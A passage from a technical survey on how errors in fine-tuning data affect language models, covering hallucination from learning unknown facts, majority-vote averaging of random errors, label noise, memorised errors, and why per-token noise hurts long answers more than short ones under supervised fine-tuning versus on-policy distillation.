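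where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown facts the model has learned. A fully learned training set of known facts gives about 44%, and one with half unknown facts gives about 36%. The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. On questions that the original model had reliably answered, accuracy was 96% with early stopping but 56% after 50 passes.

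Later work confirmed the effect but cast doubt on habit as the explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained newer Qwen and Llama models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. Accuracy on other facts the models had known fell about 15 percentage points from its peak, but it stayed stable when the training set contained only known facts.

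Kaplan and colleagues then taught a model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some of the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the model were only learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds should reduce its accuracy by a similar amount. With a million facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by no more than 4. They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also makes the model more likely to place Milan there. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

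Interference is also easier to prevent than knowledge loss from a lack of space would be. When Kaplan and colleagues penalised the model for diverging from an earlier copy's predictions, the 15-point drop shrank to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the same penalty reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7.

This evidence concerns questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. A habit of guessing might still explain how it responds to questions it could never answer. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *Stick to What You Know*, using 3,468 human-written demonstrations from OpenAssistant. They split each answer into separate claims and questioned the base model, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, about each claim that required knowledge. It could consistently recall 79%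 of these claims. They then had another model rewrite the demonstrations without the claims that the base model couldn't consistently recall.

After training on the original demonstrations, the model declined only 4 of 500 requests for a biography, and evidence supported 36% of the claims in its answers. After training on the rewritten ones, it declined 252 requests, and the supported share rose to 56%. But the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, so the gain in reliability came with a loss of much useful information. The refusals are weak evidence about habit, because the rewriting could turn a demonstration into a refusal if too little of it remained, which would directly teach the model to refuse. An older method that only removed claims the model gave a low probability produced 3 refusals and still raised the supported share to 45%.

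## When do random errors average out in fine-tuning?

Random errors average out if different demonstrators make different mistakes and the model decodes at a low temperature. As in the Paris example, the model learns the errors along with the right answers, and low-temperature decoding then removes the errors by favouring the most common answer. Experiments with chess games and invented facts support this. Experiments with reasoning problems are harder to interpret, because a pretrained model may already be able to solve them and a large model can memorise individual errors. Noise rates in this section are the share of answers that are wrong, unless the text refers to digits or steps.

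### From the average demonstrator to the majority

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked when a model can outperform everyone whose work it imitates. Suppose $k$ demonstrators answer the same prompts equally often, and demonstrator $i$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. With unlimited data, the model with the lowest log loss gives each answer its average probability,

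$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

At a temperature of 1, this model is right exactly as often as the average demonstrator, so it cannot beat the best one. If three demonstrators are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, the model is right 80% of the time.

Lowering the temperature can change this. Zhang and colleagues proved that if greedy decoding beats the best demonstrator, the model also beats that demonstrator at every sufficiently low temperature. Otherwise, there is no such guarantee.

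The simplest case is a single demonstrator who knows the right answer but sometimes picks an answer at random. For example, a chess player might do this 90% of the time in a position with 30 legal moves. The best move then has a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/30, or 13%, and every other move has 3%. A model that imitates the player and decodes greedily picks the best move every time. The same holds for any share of random moves below 100%.

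Several specialists can produce the same result. Suppose ten players each play perfectly in a different tenth of all positions and randomly in the rest. In any position, one player makes the best move and nine play at random, so the best move again has a 13% probability and every other move has 3%. The greedy model therefore plays perfectly, even though no single player is good overall.

### Chess players

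Real players do not choose their bad moves at random, so Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human games from the website Lichess. They trained language models with 50 million parameters to continue the written record of a game, character by character. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

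At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500, but they surpassed their demonstrators only at low temperatures. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions. One would expect this if weak players usually play reasonably and blunder in different ways at critical moments.

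The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1500 and 2000 players. As support, they found that the stronger group's moves varied less in common positions. This evidence is indirect, because two players can choose different moves without either being wrong, and most positions after the opening occur too rarely to measure. Still, errors shared by stronger players would explain the result, because a majority vote cannot remove them.

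### Uncorrelated errors

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for this kind of error removal: all demonstrators must cover the same range of prompts, the test prompts must come from within that range, and the demonstrators' errors must be uncorrelated.

Abreu and colleagues tested the idea on invented facts, so that the model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. Each simulated demonstrator knew a random 20% of the facts and held a false belief about each of the others, such as the wrong birthplace for a person. The demonstrators wrote ten million short paragraphs in total, which the researchers used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. With 100 demonstrators, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the demonstrators' own 20%.

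The number of demonstrators matters because each one keeps repeating their own false beliefs. With five demonstrators, there is a 33% chance that none of them knows a given fact, in which case more text from them can't supply it. With 100, about 20 know it, and the other 80 have false beliefs spread over many wrong answers.

Specialisation can also help. In another experiment, Abreu and colleagues let demonstrators write more often about subjects they knew well. With enough demonstrators, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each demonstrator knew only 1% of the facts. Abreu and colleagues present specialisation as a remedy for misconceptions that non-experts share, because experts can supply more of the data on their subject than non-experts do. But the simulation drew each demonstrator's false beliefs at random, so it did not directly test shared misconceptions.

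### Recovering more than the top answer

Greedy decoding removes errors but also reduces variety, which is a drawback when a prompt has many good answers. Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, showed that a learner can recover the whole original distribution if it knows the noise process. Their noise comes from sampling at a high temperature $T$, which replaces each probability $p$ with one proportional to $p^{1/T}$.

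In the Paris example, demonstrators who wrote "Paris" 90% of the time would write it 75% of the time at $T = 2$. A model trained on those answers learns the 75% rate, and sampling from it at a temperature of 0.5 restores the original 90%. Daras and colleagues build the correction into training instead. They flatten the model's probabilities by the same temperature before computing the loss, so that sampling at a temperature of 1 gives clean text. They trained a GPT-2 model this way on text that another model had written at a temperature high enough to make it look like gibberish, and the new model wrote readable English. Human errors follow no such known formula, so developers cannot undo them as precisely.

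### Random digits and shuffled steps

In reasoning tasks, demonstrations usually include a trace, the written working that leads to the answer. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 traces that another model had written for maths problems. They then repeated the training with traces damaged in various ways, and with a set of the same size in which every final answer was wrong. The table gives average accuracy on four maths tests.

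| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (model before fine-tuning) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| All final answers wrong | 63.1% |
| 20% of digits randomised | 64.5% |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| 100% of digits randomised | 2.7% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| 100% of steps shuffled | 56.1% |

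The majority argument predicts a collapse of this kind for the digits. Li and colleagues replaced each chosen digit with a random one from 0 to 9, which is sometimes the original digit. If they randomise a share $c$ of the digits, the right digit appears with probability $1 - c + c/10$, and every other digit with probability $c/10$. At 70%, the right digit has a probability of 0.37 and each of the others has 0.07, so it is still by far the most common. At 100%, every digit has a probability of 0.1, so the traces contain no information about which is right. At 90%, the right digit would still have a probability of 0.19, compared with 0.09 for each of the others, so accuracy should hold up until close to 100%, although Li and colleagues did not test levels between 70% and 100%.

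If the model had learned the noise exactly and sampled at a temperature of 1, it would have written a wrong digit 63% of the time in the 70% condition, and few of its solutions would have been right. Low-temperature decoding or an incomplete fit to the noise must have prevented most of these errors. The calculation is also simplified because it treats each digit separately. In a damaged trace, the earlier digits are often wrong too, so the model may have to predict the result of a sum whose terms no longer make sense.

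The wrong final answers did surprisingly little harm. Most of the 3.2-point gap comes from one 30-problem test, where the model solved nine problems instead of twelve, so chance may account for some of it. A wrong final answer may also be less noisy than it looks. If an early slip in the trace caused the error, the final answer still follows from the working just above it, and the model learns to draw the right conclusion from its own steps.

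Shuffling does more damage, although each step remains as correct as before. With all steps shuffled, fine-tuning brought no benefit. Replacing every step with one from another problem's trace was worse still, at 44.5%. After either change, the right continuation is no longer the most common one. Li and colleagues divided the traces at points where the writer reconsidered or checked something, so many steps begin with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". After shuffling, most traces therefore open with one of these words. The fine-tuned model learned this incorrect majority pattern, and over 92% of its answers opened the same way, before there was anything to reconsider.

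### Wrong answers with useful working

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared correct solutions written by people with solutions written by Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. They sorted the model's solutions by whether the final answer was right, and fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on each set. The table gives the fine-tuned model's highest accuracy on new problems.

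| Training solutions | Competition maths | School maths | Python programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, correct | 17% | 29% | 22% |
| Written by a model, right final answer | 23% | 38% | 29% |
| Written by a model, wrong final answer | 19% | 40% | 26% |

The human solutions also differ from the others in style, so the comparison doesn't show that correctness is unimportant. On competition maths, the small model's loss before any training was 0.86 on the human solutions and about 0.58 on both model-written sets, so the human solutions were harder for it to predict. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions without changing their content, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%, and from 30% to 37% for a nine-billion-parameter student model.

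The final answer is also a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. Chandra and colleagues read twenty of the larger model's solutions, ten with wrong answers and ten with right answers. Six of those with wrong answers had only minor problems, while four of those with right answers were fundamentally flawed.

Correctness mattered more in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. When the same model generated both training sets, fine-tuning on right answers led to 36% accuracy, compared with 16% for wrong answers.

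Chandra and colleagues then asked the larger model for completely flawed solutions to the competition problems, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with solutions that reached the right answer. Accuracy fell from 23% with no flawed solutions to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% when half were, 12% when three quarters were and 8% when all were. The small model had scored 12% before any fine-tuning. Random digits did not produce this steady decline. One likely reason for the difference is that a single model wrote all the flawed solutions under the same instruction, so their errors probably resemble one another. A false lemma also affects everything that follows from it, whereas a random digit may affect very little.

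### Wrong labels and untidy prompts

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares the effects of wrong answers with those of typing and grammar errors in the prompts, at noise rates of 20%, 30% and 40%. It covers GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (seven billion), all with greedy decoding. In sentiment classification, a wrong answer is the opposite label, "positive" for "negative" or the reverse. In question answering and translation, it is an unrelated answer from the same dataset.

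The scores below are accuracy for sentiment, word overlap with the correct answer (F1) for question answering, and similarity to a reference translation (BLEU) for translation. The last column gives the range of scores across both kinds of prompt error and all three noise rates.

| Task and model | Clean | 20% wrong answers | 30% | 40% | Typing or grammar errors, 20–40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
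| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 | 90.9–91.7 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.0–94.5 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 93.8–94.4 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 | 34.9–44.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6–70.7 |
| Questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7–86.9 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.8–5.1 |
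| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.0–45.4 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 51.7–53.1 |

The sentiment results are roughly what the theory of random errors predicts for a limited amount of data. With only two labels, every error gives the same wrong label, so at 40% noise the right label leads by only 60 to 40. Scores fall most sharply between 30% and 40% noise, as the noise approaches the 50% limit. The two larger models' translation results also fit the theory, since unrelated sentences give many different wrong translations and lower these models' scores by at most 2.4 points.

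Question answering fits the theory less well. Its wrong answers are also spread across many alternatives, yet Qwen2 lost 18 points at 40% noise. This may be because unrelated answers that begin with the same word, such as "the", combine their probability at the first token, but the study does not test this. Some of the other results must reflect chance variation between training runs, because Llama-2's question-answering score dropped to 52.2 at 30% noise and recovered to 73.9 at 40%, and its sentiment score was higher at 30% noise than with clean labels.

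Typing and grammar errors mostly did little harm, because they affected only the prompts and left the answers correct. This shows that fine-tuning can tolerate untidy prompts, but such errors are not label noise.

### Does the model already know the task?

The superficial alignment hypothesis can explain at most part of the reasoning results. It suggests that the models could already solve the problems and learned only a format from the traces. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve more than half of the test problems before Li and colleagues fine-tuned it, and this prior ability may have limited the effect of random digits. However, traces in which every digit was random kept the format and still reduced accuracy from 56.7% to 2.7%, so the model must have learned from their content as well.

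Models trained from scratch are a cleaner test because they have no earlier knowledge. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained such models to find paths through mazes. Each demonstration contained a record of how a standard search algorithm had explored the maze, followed by a correct path. In one version, they paired every maze with the search record of a different maze.

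The model trained on these swapped traces found a valid path in 83.3% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on correct traces and 10.0% for one trained on paths without traces. Earlier knowledge cannot explain this result, and neither can a majority vote over the steps, since the swapped traces contained no correct majority. However, the final paths in the training data were always correct. A useless trace apparently does not prevent a model from learning correct answers, and the extra tokens before the answer may help.

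Swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the swapped share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. If all the traces are irrelevant, a model can learn to work out the path from the maze alone, but if only some are, it has no reliable signal for when to use them.

This result may not extend to longer calculations. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) covers school maths problems whose steps a program can check. Compared with training on correct traces, training on swapped traces led to sharply lower accuracy as problems required more operations.

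### Memorised errors

Most fine-tuning datasets contain each prompt only once, so there are no correct answers to the same prompt to offset a wrong one. A large model can therefore memorise the wrong answer, as image networks memorise wrong labels.

A model can memorise wrong answers and still answer other prompts correctly. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to add four-digit numbers, using training data in which 5% of the answers were wrong. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the right first digit for nearly all problems, including those with wrong answers in the training data. It began to memorise the errors after about 5,000 steps and eventually repeated almost all of them, but remained nearly perfect on new problems. Even then, Du and colleagues could often read the right digit from the model's middle layers, although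 a later layer replaced it with the memorised one.

Heavier noise can affect new problems too. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where numbers return to 0 after 112, and gave up to 80% of the training problems a random wrong answer. At 80%, the right answer to a problem has a 20% chance of appearing and each wrong one has about 0.7%, so across many copies of the problem the right answer would easily be the most common. But the training data had only one copy of each problem, and memorised errors distorted the networks' answers to new problems.

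The network had still learned the rule. Networks that learn modular addition represent numbers as waves, and when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, accuracy on new problems became nearly perfect. The errors had averaged out inside the network but not in its output. Greedy decoding could not have helped, because Liu and Lu already counted only the network's top answer. Their filter depends on the known structure of modular addition, and a more general method they tried recovered less accuracy.

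Stopping training early does not dependably prevent a network from memorising errors, although it would have done so in Du and colleagues' experiment. Liu and Lu found that their networks began to fit the wrong answers slightly before the right ones, and saw the same order in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. They attribute this to computing each update from the whole dataset at once, which can give wrong labels more influence than clean ones. Both arithmetic experiments also used tasks where one rule covers every problem, which is not true of isolated facts such as names and dates.

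Training may fail to find a rule even when one exists and errors are rare. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes an experiment on parity in which some demonstrations worked towards the answer in a chain of steps, each wrong with probability 0.1. That error rate is far below the 50% limit for a single step, but the trained model's answers seemed uncorrelated with the correct ones. Reinforcement learning afterwards could still produce a model that solved new problems, given a suitable algorithm and sampling temperature.

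## Why do small errors matter more in long answers?

A long answer gives the writer more chances to make an error, and each error changes the text that the rest of the answer has to follow. If the demonstrations are clean and the model can match the demonstrator exactly, SFT needs no more demonstrations for long answers than for short ones. But if there is even a small probability of error at each token (the noise rate η in this section), the number of demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with length.

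### Long answers without noise

Theorists long expected imitation to get worse with length even when the demonstrations were perfect. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classical argument in 2010. Suppose a model gets one token in 1,000 wrong when continuing text like the demonstrator's. After its first mistake, the text no longer resembles the training data, and in the worst case every later token is wrong. On average, a 100-token answer then contains about 5 wrong tokens and a 200-token answer about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors.

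Foster and colleagues showed that this is too pessimistic about log loss. The losses at the individual tokens add up to minus the logarithm of the whole answer's probability, so SFT already fits whole answers, and the error rate per token can fall as answers get longer. They measured the fit with Hellinger distance, which describes how little two distributions overlap. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over answers $y$, the squared distance is

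$$D(P,Q) = 1-\sum_y \sqrt{P(y)\,Q(y)}.$$

The squared Hellinger distance between two answer distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never produce the same answer. If the demonstrator always gives the same answer to a prompt and the model gives that answer with probability $p$, the squared distance is $1-\sqrt{p}$. A model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.999 has a squared distance of 0.05 when the answer has 100 tokens, but 0.39 when it has 1,000. Keeping the distance small therefore requires a lower error rate per token when answers are longer.

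SFT can still meet this requirement. Under the log-loss guarantee given earlier, which requires one of $|\Pi|$ candidate models to match the demonstrator exactly, the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of $|\Pi|$ and does not depend on the length of the answers.

The simplest proof assumes a demonstrator who always gives the same answer to a prompt. An answer in which the model and demonstrator disagree counts once, however many disagreements it contains. Both write the same text until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement is the same on the demonstrator's text, used for training, as on the model's own. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, a learner gains nothing by asking the demonstrator about the learner's own attempts.

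The guarantee requires the model to use the same parameters at every position, as language models do. With separate parameters for each position, the logarithm of $|\Pi|$ would grow with length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation noticeably worse. Imitation did get worse with length on a text task that required closing brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex network that longer bracket sequences require, which suggests that a model's capacity can limit its performance.

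### When the model cannot match the demonstrator

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where no candidate model matches the demonstrator exactly. Minimizing log loss can then select a bad model even though a good one is available, and the risk grows with the length of the answer.

Suppose we compare two models on prompts that each have one demonstrated answer of 1,000 tokens. Model A gives the demonstrated answer with certainty, except on one prompt in 10,000, where it gives each demonstrated token a probability of only 1%. The loss on that rare prompt is about 4,600, which adds 0.46 to the average. Model B gives every demonstrated answer a probability of 65%, for a loss of 0.43 per prompt. B therefore has the lower log loss, although sampling from A produces the demonstrated answer 99.99% of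 the time. If the answers had ten tokens, A's average loss would be below 0.005, far lower than B's. In this example, greedy decoding would make B produce the demonstrated answer every time, because each demonstrated token is B's most probable one.

Rohatgi and colleagues found that training with log loss can produce a model whose squared distance is about $H$ times that of the best candidate, where $H$ is the number of tokens. They also proved that every training objective that adds up separate losses for each token has a factor proportional to $H$ in the worst case. That proof uses models with separate parameters for each position, so it doesn't apply directly to language models.

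The data contain enough information to avoid the problem. A method that compares pairs of candidates by the probabilities they give to whole answers stays within a constant factor of the best candidate, however long the answers are. But it requires finding the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, which is impractical for a large network.

This kind of mismatch is likely when a small model imitates a much larger one. But it can't explain why on-policy distillation, where a teacher scores the student's own answers, also tends to beat SFT when the student and teacher have the same architecture.

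### An expert who slips

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, propose noise as the explanation. They assume a clean expert whom the learner wants to match and a noisy version whom it can observe. At each token, the noisy expert follows the clean one with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws the token from a corrupting policy:

$$\pi_\eta(a\mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^\star(a\mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a\mid s).$$

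Here $s$ is the prompt and the text so far, $a$ is the next token, $\pi^\star$ is the clean expert and $\nu$ is the corrupting policy. A wrong token stays in the text, and the expert continues from that text.

Sriraman and colleagues first assume, unrealistically, that the learner knows η and ν exactly. It can then add the same noise to every candidate and pick the one whose noisy version best fits the demonstrations. Even so, their guarantee requires $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ times as many demonstrations as with clean data, which is the factor given in the table.

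| Noise rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| 1% | 2.8 | 24,000 | over 10⁴³ |

The factor by which noise multiplies the data requirement depends mainly on the average number of corrupted tokens in an answer, which is the per-token error rate η times the answer length $H$. The factor is small when most answers contain no corrupted tokens and very large when nearly all contain several. For a single yes-or-no label, 1% random noise raises the data requirement by only about 4%.

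Small errors matter more in long answers because they can hide the part of the answer that the learner needs to see. In Sriraman and colleagues' worst case, two candidates behave identically until the last step, where one is right and the other wrong. Any earlier error leads to a dead end, where they also behave identically. Only a demonstration with no earlier errors shows which candidate is right. With 1% noise and 1,000 steps, that happens in about one demonstration in 23,000. The clean expert always reaches the last step, so a learner that guesses wrong there fails on every answer.

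Sriraman and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, every method that learns only from a fixed set of demonstrations faces nearly the same exponential penalty, so using those demonstrations more cleverly would not avoid it.

### Asking about the model's own text

Small errors matter much less if the learner can query the noisy expert. The learner writes an answer, and at each position the expert gives the token it would write next. The learner uses these tokens only as training labels and doesn't add them to the answer, so a corrupted token spoils one label without affecting the rest of the answer.

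In the worst case above, the learner can follow the steps it already knows until it reaches the last one, then ask what to do. The reply is corrupted only 1% of the time, so asking a few times is enough to identify the correct step. Robotics researchers have used a similar procedure, called DAgger, since 2011, but they designed it for experts who make no mistakes.

Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm for this setting, NAIL, gives every candidate model a weight. In each round it writes an answer by sampling from the weighted average of the candidates, collects one noisy reply per token, and raises the weights of the candidates whose noisy versions made those replies likely. The data it needs grows with $H^2/(1-\eta)^2$, which is polynomial in length. They also proved that any method for this setting needs a number of rounds at least proportional to $H$ in the worst case.

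A polynomial can be larger than an exponential, however. NAIL's guarantee also covers experts who vary their wording. For these experts, the bound for fixed demonstrations is worse than the one in the table, because noise can hide differences in tokens they seldom use. The comparison below is for 1% noise and leaves out constants and the factors that both bounds share.

| Length of answer | Fixed demonstrations | Questions about the learner's own text |
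|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 175 | 10,200 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.3 million | 1.0 million |
| 2,000 tokens | 54 billion | 4.1 million |

At this noise rate, the theory therefore guarantees an advantage from asking questions only for answers of roughly a thousand tokens or more. Asking may require less than the theory suggests, since there is a gap between NAIL's guarantee and the proven minimum.

### When the noise is unknown

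A developer seldom knows how often demonstrators err or what their errors look like. Without that knowledge, it can be impossible to tell what the expert would do without errors. If an expert gives lengths in metres 90% of the time and in feet 10%, the answers in feet may be mistakes or a legitimate alternative, and the data look the same either way.

Sriraman and colleagues remove this ambiguity with three assumptions. The clean expert has exactly one right continuation at every point. The noise rate is at most some known α. And the errors are spread out, so that no single token receives more than a share ρ of the corrupting policy's probability. The right token then appears with probability at least 1 − α and any particular wrong token with probability at most αρ, so the right token is the most common one as long as

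$$\alpha(1+\rho) < 1.$$

This is the majority condition for random errors again, applied to each token.

Under these assumptions, NAILGUN, a greedy version of the algorithm, needs a number of rounds that doesn't depend on answer length. It always writes the token with the most weight, and it multiplies a candidate's weight by a fixed number for every reply that the candidate matches. An answer that contains a mistake shifts weight, on average, from the wrong candidates to the right one by at least a fixed amount, regardless of the answer's length. NAILGUN's factor is below 1.05, compared with 24,000 for fixed demonstrations of 1,000 tokens at 1% noise.

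The assumptions fit typing slips reasonably well, but not shared misconceptions, where the same wrong token can be the most common reply. Asking the same people about the model's own text would then only collect the misconception again.

### Two experiments

Sriraman and colleagues tested the theory with an addition task designed to resemble the worst case. A small network had to add 31 numbers between 0 and 6, writing each running total modulo 7, so totals restart from 0 after 6. In the noisy condition, η was 0.2, and a corrupted token was a random digit. After the first wrong total, everything the expert wrote was random. Only about 0.3% of the noisy demonstrations, roughly 9,000 out of 3 million, had no errors.

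The experiments compared SFT with standard on-policy distillation and with a practical version of NAIL, which uses ordinary network training instead of weights over candidates. The last two differ mainly in that the student samples its answers at temperature 1 in standard distillation and generates them greedily in NAIL.

SFT learned fastest from clean demonstrations, as Foster and colleagues' theory would suggest. NAIL reached perfect accuracy with noisy demonstrations, while SFT and standard distillation learned nothing from them.

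Standard distillation failed, so asking the teacher about the student's own text was not enough. In this task, the teacher also replied at random whenever the student's text already contained a wrong total, so a student that sampled its tokens often made the teacher's feedback random. NAIL still worked when the student sampled at a low temperature, but it did much worse at higher temperatures. In some versions of the task with shorter sums or less noise, a little noise helped SFT, perhaps because it exposed the network to more varied text.

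The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The teacher was a Gemma model with a billion parameters. The student was a Gemma model with 270 million parameters and solved 9% of the problems before training. Sriraman and colleagues used the same model as both a clean and a noisy teacher by sampling from it at temperatures of 1 and 4. It solved 60% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4, where its answers often degenerated into random characters.

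All the on-policy methods clearly beat SFT with the clean teacher, and the best reached about 40%. Noise can't be the main reason for that gap. The student was probably too small to match the teacher, which is the case Rohatgi and colleagues analyze.

With the noisy teacher, SFT and standard distillation failed completely. NAIL made some progress when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for tokens the student proposed. The paper's main text describes this as the only method that worked, but its appendix reports that a version trained on tokens sampled from the teacher also beat the student's starting score.

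This noise is milder for on-policy training than the teacher's score of zero suggests. A temperature of 4 flattens the teacher's probabilities but doesn't change their order, so the right token can still rank first at each step even though a whole sampled answer is gibberish. Asking the teacher for one token at a time should therefore help here, but few human errors resemble this kind of noise.

### How reliable is a teacher on unfamiliar text?

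The theory assumes that the expert is equally reliable whatever text it continues, but a real teacher may do worse on text it would never have written. *Proposing Better Rollouts for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) therefore models a teacher whose signals become noisier as the student's text becomes less likely under the teacher. In experiments with a small student, *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the strongest teacher was not necessarily the best, because a large gap between teacher and student can make the teacher's signal counterproductive.

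Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, measured how often the teacher's signal is wrong. They took right and wrong answers to maths problems from a student model with 1.7 billion parameters and checked whether each teacher encouraged or discouraged the tokens of the final result. A teacher with 4 billion parameters gave the wrong signal in 31% of cases. A teacher with 235 billion gave the wrong signal in 51%, because it discouraged nearly all of the student's results, including 98% of the right ones.

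The errors hardly mattered, since a student trained only on answers with wrong signals improved about as much as one trained only on answers without them. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and equally discouraged the 20% of tokens to which the student had given the lowest probability. This worked about as well as standard distillation, so much of the benefit may come from making unlikely tokens rarer, which resembles lowering the temperature, rather than from the teacher's corrections.

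That explanation is plausible for a pretrained student that already solves some of the problems, but it doesn't explain the addition experiment, because discouraging unlikely tokens could not have taught a network to add. Ding and Zhang also checked the signal only at the final result, so the teacher may have given better guidance on earlier steps.

A teacher that gives a weak signal may still be able to do the task well. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) studied agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and had the teacher take over late in an attempt, at points where it disagreed most with the untrained student. In every environment, the teacher did better from there than the student had. The teacher's scores for single tokens may not reflect how well it would do the task itself.

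### Why random digits did so little damage

The exponential bound seems to conflict with a finding by Li and colleagues. Randomising 70% of the digits in reasoning traces lowered a pretrained model's accuracy by only about four percentage points. At that rate, even a trace with 20 digits has about one chance in 400 million of being free of errors. If the model could learn only from error-free traces, it could have learned nothing.

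Li and colleagues changed the digits after a model had written the complete traces using the correct numbers. The words, the order of the steps and the unchanged digits therefore still followed a sound solution. In Sriraman and colleagues' addition task, the expert continued from its mistakes, so nothing after the first one was useful. The pretrained model's earlier ability probably helped too.

Human demonstrations probably fall between these two cases. Someone who miscalculates in the third line of a solution will usually apply the right method to the wrong number from then on, so the later lines still teach the method. People also notice and correct some of their mistakes, which is impossible in the worst-case construction. Their errors are rarely independent from token to token. A writer who misreads the question may write a thousand fluent tokens answering a different one, and the share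 of such answers then matters rather than their length.

The worst case is more realistic for tasks in which an early mistake makes the later steps impossible. If a demonstrator often breaks the installation at the start of a long software task, few demonstrations will show the final steps. A model that can already complete the installation could reach those steps itself and get a teacher's advice there.

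## What happens when errors are shared or deliberate?

When demonstrators make the same mistake, the wrong answer can become the most common one. More demonstrations then make the model more likely to learn it. A pretrained model can sometimes outperform a flawed supervisor, but only if it doesn't easily learn to imitate the supervisor's errors. Wrong answers about one subject can also change how a model behaves on unrelated ones, an effect that classical theory does not cover. In this section, the noise rate is the share of answers that are wrong.

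### Why more data does not help

If a model learns the most common answer in its demonstrations, adding demonstrations makes it more likely to learn what most writers believe, whether or not that belief is true. Suppose 60% of a large pool of writers hold the same false belief and the rest know the right answer. The model has a 60% chance of learning the wrong answer from one demonstration, a 75% chance from 11 and a 98% chance from 101. If only 40% of the writers held the false belief, the chances would be 40%, 25% and 2%.

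Comparing the writers with one another doesn't reveal an error they all share. Suppose three writers estimate a quantity at 12, 13 and 14. If the true value is 13, their errors are small and cancel out. If it is 3, all three are about 10 too high, but the differences between their answers are the same. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for several imperfect supervisors. The supervisors' disagreements show how their errors differ, but not the error they have in common. Finding that error takes outside information, such as some labels known to be correct.

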